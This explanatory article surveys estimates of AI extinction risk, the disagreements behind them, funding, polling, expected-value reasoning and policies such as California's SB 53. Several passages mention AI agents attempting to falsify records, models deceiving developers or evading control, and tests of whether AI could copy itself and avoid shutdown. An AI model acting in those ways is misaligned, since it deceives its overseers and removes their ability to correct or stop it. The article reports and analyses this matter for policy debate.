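| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (based on a mean) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
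| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 40–60% |

The two highest figures come from people who chose to attend a meeting about the danger, so they reflect what worried people believe and don't represent experts or the public in general.

The language models' answers varied far less than those of human experts, with nine in ten between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than 241 people reaching the same conclusion separately, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including the human surveys, and their developers trained them in how to express opinions.

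Forecasting websites such as Metaculus cannot reward honest forecasts of human extinction as they do honest forecasts of an election. A forecaster who says there is no risk will look right as long as people survive, and one who says 10 percent will never get credit for being right. Users may try to be honest anyway.

### The forecasters' record on AI

Nobody can yet score the tournament's predictions for 2100, but 38 of its 172 questions had answers by 2025. One was about the mathematical olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave what happened an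 average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists gave it 24.6 percent.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change.

The mistake about the olympiad should affect an estimate of extinction, but not by much. Someone who trusted both groups equally at first would put the risk at 1.7 percent, halfway between 0.4 and 3. The specialists gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' rule they should now get about 79 percent of the weight. The new estimate is

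0.79 × 3 + 0.21 × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 percent.

Ignoring the superforecasters completely would raise the estimate only to 3 percent. A higher estimate would mean that the specialists were too optimistic as well, which is possible, since they did underestimate AI.

Forecasters can also be wrong about the speed of AI progress without being wrong about its consequences. By May 2023, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument thought powerful AI was more likely by 2070 than he had. Their overall probability of catastrophe was lower than his because they doubted that such systems would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that people would fail to recover from it. An AI system's gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about whether either would happen.

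Their low estimates still call for some caution, because a forecaster who assumes that little will change would miss an unprecedented disaster. That assumption is usually right, which is why the simple rule did well in the tournament. It would also correctly dismiss many disasters that never come, and the record so far cannot show whether an AI catastrophe is one of those. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

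More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the specialists 9 percent. If he does, the superforecasters will have made a second large error about AI's abilities, but their views on what AGI would lead to will remain mostly untested.

### Why the two sides do not converge

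The tournament's organizers gave people four months to share their best arguments and paid them to do it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much. One participant later complained that their group had hardly argued, so the result may partly reflect a lack of effort.

The Institute then recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a more intensive method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Again, neither group changed its estimate much.

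The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, which suggests that a few more years of evidence may not settle the matter.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by causing a major fall in population, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. Severe harm includes more than extinction, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But they suggest that many sceptics doubt that the danger will come soon more than they doubt that it exists.

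Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same question without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. They then looked for the disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

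About 40 percent of these concerned causes, such as whether a network of friendly AI systems could contain a hostile one. Another 26 percent concerned what will happen, 19 percent present facts, and only 11 percent values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

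The guests on one podcast do not represent everyone in the debate, and people do not always state their values in an interview. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found that the dispute was mainly about causes and forecasts. If so, experiments on how AI systems behave could in principle bring the sides closer, which they could not do if the sides simply wanted different things. However, each side has a theory that can explain most of the results, as the dispute over good behavior in tests shows.

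### Moods with decimal points

Pinker dismisses estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith had admitted that his own central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and he called this a reason not to put too much weight on the estimate.

Pinker is right that these estimates deserve less trust than a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a 70 percent chance of rain hundreds of times, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of those days. No comparable record exists for predictions of human extinction. Asking more researchers does not make up for the missing record, because they can all share the same mistake.

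But giving up numbers would not remove the guesswork. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Carlsmith similarly says that publishing his figures makes it easier for critics to say where he went wrong. The figures allowed Soares to reply to him premise by premise.

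AI Impacts adds that any policy on AI relies on a guess about the future, whether or not anyone states the odds. A government that does nothing about extinction is acting as though the risk were very small or impossible to reduce. Its officials may be right, but they are guessing just as much as someone who puts the risk at 5 percent. This is a good reason to make estimates, though it does not make any particular estimate reliable.

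An estimate that shifts with mood can still carry some information if it stays within a limited range. Carlsmith's varied by a factor of ten but never came near LeCun's 0.01 percent or Yudkowsky's near certainty. A reader can reasonably use such figures to distinguish a negligible risk from one of a few percent, or a few percent from near certainty, but not 5 percent from 8. An argument about how much to spend on prevention should not depend on a difference that small.

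Averaging the two camps' estimates does not solve the problem either. Someone who gives the sceptics' 0.12 percent and the worried group's 20 percent an even chance of being right ends up at about 10 percent, almost all of it from the higher figure. The average would hardly change if the sceptics' estimate were a hundred times smaller, so it depends mostly on how much credence the worried group deserves. Deciding that requires assessing their arguments about alignment and control, which averaging does not do.

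## Whether extinction or near-term hazards should come first

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at a few percent can still think governments should deal first with fraud, surveillance and the other harms AI already causes. The order matters most if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Richards and colleagues assumed in 2023 that it does, and researchers have since tested part of this assumption.

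### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

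If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should give those harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dash means the study did not use that measure.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
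| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six results for immediate harm is negative, a fall of 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the striking results that testing so many will produce by chance. After the correction, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It did not recur in the last study, in June, which had a larger sample. Participants in every group of that study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

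This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers care less about present harms, but it can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate one highly without lowering their rating of the other. Legislatures, newspapers and foundations have to choose between them because hearing days, front-page space and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

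### Legislatures and regulators

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think the damage to institutions is already happening. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support and little discussion of the power of large technology companies. They argue that the focus on existential risk hinders the regulation of present harms. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes caused by their models.

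A review of academic papers cannot show what legislators would have done otherwise, but California's record suggests that they can address both extinction and near-term hazards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in September 2024, after signing 17 other bills on generative AI within a month, including some on deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law on catastrophic risk. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. He also vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers, but opposition from business groups explains that veto better than fear of extinction does.

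Britain is a better example for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on more serious risks instead of bias, a near-term concern. Those risks included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so extinction did not simply replace bias.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument as a chain of causes, in which talk of existential risk feeds hype and gives executives more influence over policy, which distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the causal links unproven. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. Uuk works for the Future of Life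 Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, so he has a stake in the answer. Their objection is still sound, although the links may exist even if they are unproven. A stronger test would compare hearings, enforcement budgets and news coverage before and after events such as the 2023 Statement or Coxon's resignation.

### Where the money goes

Charitable funding leans heavily toward catastrophic risk. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety, whose grants totaled about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to total $1.85 billion in 2026. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 and has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. The combined totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

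For the other side, *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026) mentions half a billion dollars from ten foundations for work on AI ethics, fairness and governance. This matches the sum that a coalition called Humanity AI pledged in October 2025 to spend over five years, or about $100 million a year. Almeida also includes $40 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so the two categories overlap. Not all "AI safety" money is meant to prevent extinction, either. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people in its program.

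Even allowing for these problems, philanthropists probably spend several times as much on catastrophic risk as on AI ethics. This spending may not have come at the expense of AI ethics, though. Coefficient Giving works in about a dozen fields, so if it stopped funding AI work, it might put the money into pandemics or global health rather than biased hiring software. The figures also leave out spending by governments and universities, and by banks on their own fraud defenses. All of this giving is small compared with the industry's own resources. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than 40 times what the listed funders expect to give all year.

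### What Americans want

Polls taken after the September warnings found people worried about both kinds of danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

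Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Given that overlap, at least six in ten must have called both a high priority, so most of the public evidently does not see a choice between them.

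People also want AI to develop more slowly. In Labow's survey, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

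The issue is becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share among conservatives has barely changed, at 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Such polls show what voters would support but are weak evidence about which danger is greater.

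### The expected-value argument

People who argue for putting extinction first usually multiply the size of the loss by a change in its probability. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, a figure based on the small risks people take in ordinary life. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to accept an added 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million in extra pay for one expected death.

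The United States has about 340 million people. A policy that cut their risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives on average, worth

340,000,000 × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.

Cutting the risk by 0.0001 percentage points would still be worth $3.4 billion. On this reasoning, a $1 billion program pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about one part in 3.4 million.

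In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its economic output during the COVID pandemic in response to a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of output per person. That would justify spending more than 5 percent of output a year for 20 years. Jones then built a model in which spending reduces the risk only partly. In most of the cases he considered, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of output a year, or about $300 billion for the United States.

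Jones reached this result without giving any value to future generations, so his argument is not open to the common objection that people who fear extinction care more about imaginary descendants than about anyone alive. Counting future generations would make the figure far higher.

### Whether the arithmetic can be trusted

Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy the United States unless the government pays him $1,000, and officials think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can and will do it. By the same arithmetic, avoiding that chance is worth $3,400, so they should pay. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

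Most people who fear AI reply that their estimates are nowhere near one in a trillion. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, defends the ordinary principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to investigate a risk of even 0.1 percent. But the case for a particular grant depends on how much that grant would reduce the risk, which can be a minuscule amount even when the risk is substantial.

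Nobody has measured how much any amount of spending would reduce the risk of extinction, and some of it could make things worse. Fear of AI helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, and Nielsen warns that alignment research can speed up dangerous progress. Suppose a $100 million program has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is

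(0.60 − 0.40) × 0.00001 × 340,000,000 × $10 million = $6.8 billion.

If the odds are 49 to 51 instead, the program does $680 million of expected harm. The enormous stakes magnify a small error of judgment as much as a success. Jones's model can estimate how much effective spending would be worth, but people still have to find spending that is effective.

The value of $10 million a life also becomes unreliable for large changes in risk. Applying it to the certain death of every American gives $3.4 quadrillion, which is about a hundred times the country's annual output and more than anyone could pay. This matters little for a cut of 0.0001 points, but it makes precise figures in the trillions doubtful.

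Another objection is that the calculation ignores fairness. It counts every expected death equally and leaves out losses that have no agreed price, such as a wrongful arrest. People harmed by AI today often gain little from it, while the companies that cause the harm can profit. Many people think that whoever causes an injury has a duty to stop, even if the same money could prevent a larger expected loss elsewhere. But extinction would also kill the people being harmed now, so fairness is a reason to protect them from present harms but not to ignore the risk of extinction.

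The two approaches lead to different choices when money is limited. Suppose that spending $1 billion to secure hospitals against cyberattacks would reliably prevent 200 deaths, a benefit worth $2 billion. To match that benefit, a program against extinction costing the same would have to lower the risk by about 0.00006 percentage points, a change too small for any study to detect. Someone who insists on measurable results will choose the hospitals, and someone who thinks the program would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points will consider that choice a serious mistake. Most of this disagreement is about how well the program would work, so people who place the same value on human life can still disagree.

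### Policies that serve both aims

Many policies do not require choosing between extinction and near-term hazards. The best ones help prevent ordinary harm and also give people a better chance of noticing or stopping a system that escapes control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopts some policies of this kind, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

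| Policy | Use against near-term hazards | Use against loss of control | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated failures | Gives warning while systems are still weak | Requires reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
| Outside audits | Can find bias, privacy and security flaws | Can find dangerous abilities and weak controls | Requires disclosure of outside evaluators' role, but no audit |
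| Cybersecurity | Protects hospitals, banks and power grids | Makes it harder to steal a model, or for one to break out | Requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased models |
| Liability | Compensates victims and rewards caution | Makes careless testing expensive | Allows state fines of up to $1 million, but gives victims no new right to sue |
| Pause | Does little about systems already in use | Gives researchers more time | None |
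| Limits on open models | Can hinder some criminals | Keep strong models in fewer hands | None |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It will require them to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Both laws mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The law does not cover biased hiring tools, face scanning by police, or a chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself. Critics are right that such a law can leave most present harms untouched, though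 other laws may cover them.

The definition is also narrow for people who fear loss of control. A loss of control counts as a critical incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The agents' attempts to falsify records might count under a separate provision about models that deceive their developers, but only if the attempts showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A system for reporting near misses, like the one in aviation, would be more useful to both sides, because a near miss can expose the same fault as a crash.

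An audit addresses both extinction risk and near-term hazards only if the auditors test for both. A team that checks whether a model can help make a virus will not necessarily notice that the model gives worse medical advice to women. But auditors of either kind need access to the model, protection from retaliation and the right to publish their results, so a law that gave them these things would help both.

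A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, and this limit on liability matters more for extinction than for fraud. At $10 million a life, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would cover 150,000 deaths, and its shareholders would lose nothing more if it killed more people than that. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller failures that have the same causes.

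### Where the aims conflict

Pausing the training of more powerful models would do little for people whom existing software already harms, and it would delay benefits. Suppose new AI would save 10,000 American lives a year through better medicine. To save as many American lives on average, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. People who think a year of alignment research would lower it far more than that will consider the pause worthwhile, but those who expect a foreign rival to use the year to catch up may think the pause would raise the risk.

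Not everyone concerned with present harms would oppose a pause, however. Many of them already want to slow the construction of data centers, which a pause would probably do. Those who think companies are releasing products faster than regulators can study them also have reason to favor one.

Limits on open models divide the two groups more sharply. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. This alarms people who fear that a criminal or a rogue agent will use it. But open models let researchers look for bias without a company's permission and let a hospital keep patients' data on its own computers. Richards and colleagues warned that limits on them could also strengthen monopolies.

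As a compromise, a government could leave most open models alone and restrict only those that give substantial help with, say, biological weapons. People would still disagree about where to draw the line and who should draw it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act settles this, since neither imposes a pause or bans open models. The conflicts are real, but they mostly concern laws that states have not passed.

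### Harms that add up

Some researchers reject the choice because they think present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have withstood. Her scenario combines manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, economic disruption and violations of rights.

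Simple arithmetic shows why small changes could matter. Suppose a shock causes a collapse only if three independent safeguards all fail, perhaps the power grid, the banks and public trust in official advice. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of collapse is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent.

If AI raises each of the three chances to 30 percent, the chance of all three happening together rises from 0.1 percent to 2.7 percent, or 27 times as high, even though no single change would look like a threat to civilization.

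*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that today's AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war or a pandemic without directly killing anyone, though it could also help people deal with them. It is therefore unclear whether AI makes civilization more fragile overall. A collapse might not be permanent, and RAND's work suggests that many people would survive it. The paper's argument is strongest as a reason to protect institutions that people need in any emergency.

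In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk that does not depend on a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs enough people to obey him. If AI can do this work more cheaply, the people who run these institutions lose a practical reason to care what everyone else wants.

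Taxes are one example of how this might happen, even if no AI system seeks power. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than 80 percent of US federal revenue. If AI replaced most workers, the government would depend much more on the owners of AI and would have more reason to please them. They could use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change. Each company or agency that handed a task to AI might be acting sensibly, since refusing would leave it behind its competitors.

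Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most do not work, yet governments in rich democracies take great care not to upset them, because they vote. Political rights can evidently protect people whom the economy does not need. But people still staff the courts, the police and the army in these societies, and nobody knows whether voting would protect a whole population after machines had taken over those jobs too.

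The evidence so far does not show that this process is far advanced. Employment and wages in the United States were still rising in May 2026. Researchers could watch for a steep fall in the share of income that goes to workers, or for officials who can no longer explain or overrule AI's decisions. These signs would be more informative than the number of chatbot users, since a person can use AI heavily and still be in charge.

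If Kulveit and colleagues are right, limits on corporate power and on automated government also protect against an existential catastrophe, which gives people worried about extinction a reason to support some of Gebru's aims. But present harms still differ in how much they matter to humanity's future. A law against deepfake pornography may be well worth having even though it would do almost nothing to prevent disempowerment. Someone who expects a sudden takeover within five years will still want to deal with that first.

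### What warnings can cost

Warnings of extinction can themselves cause harm. According to *On AI Doom*, someone tried to kill Sam Altman in 2026 with a Molotov cocktail, which reached only a driveway gate. Documents the suspect was carrying described a belief that AI companies were driving humanity toward almost certain extinction.

One attack is weak evidence about the millions of people who have heard the same warnings and harmed nobody. But the claim that extinction is nearly certain carries a particular danger, because someone who believes it may think almost any act is justified if it might save everyone. That reasoning has the same flaw as the expected-value argument for a grant with unknown effects. Killing an executive would leave his company and its competitors in business, and could discredit the people asking for regulation. Yudkowsky has said governments should use force if necessary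 to enforce a halt, but he rejects violence by individuals. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of work on extinction risk, has said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence.

A less obvious risk of emphasizing extinction is fatalism. People who think nothing can prevent a disaster have no reason to vote, campaign or do safety research, which is why Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. Polls do not show that most Americans are this fatalistic. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. That is more than the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival, so this concern and support for regulation can coexist.

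Research on health campaigns suggests that frightening messages work better when they also include practical advice, such as where to get a vaccine. The same may be true of warnings about AI, though an individual can do much less about superintelligence than about influenza. A warning that names a specific law or safety test gives people something to support and gives critics something to check.
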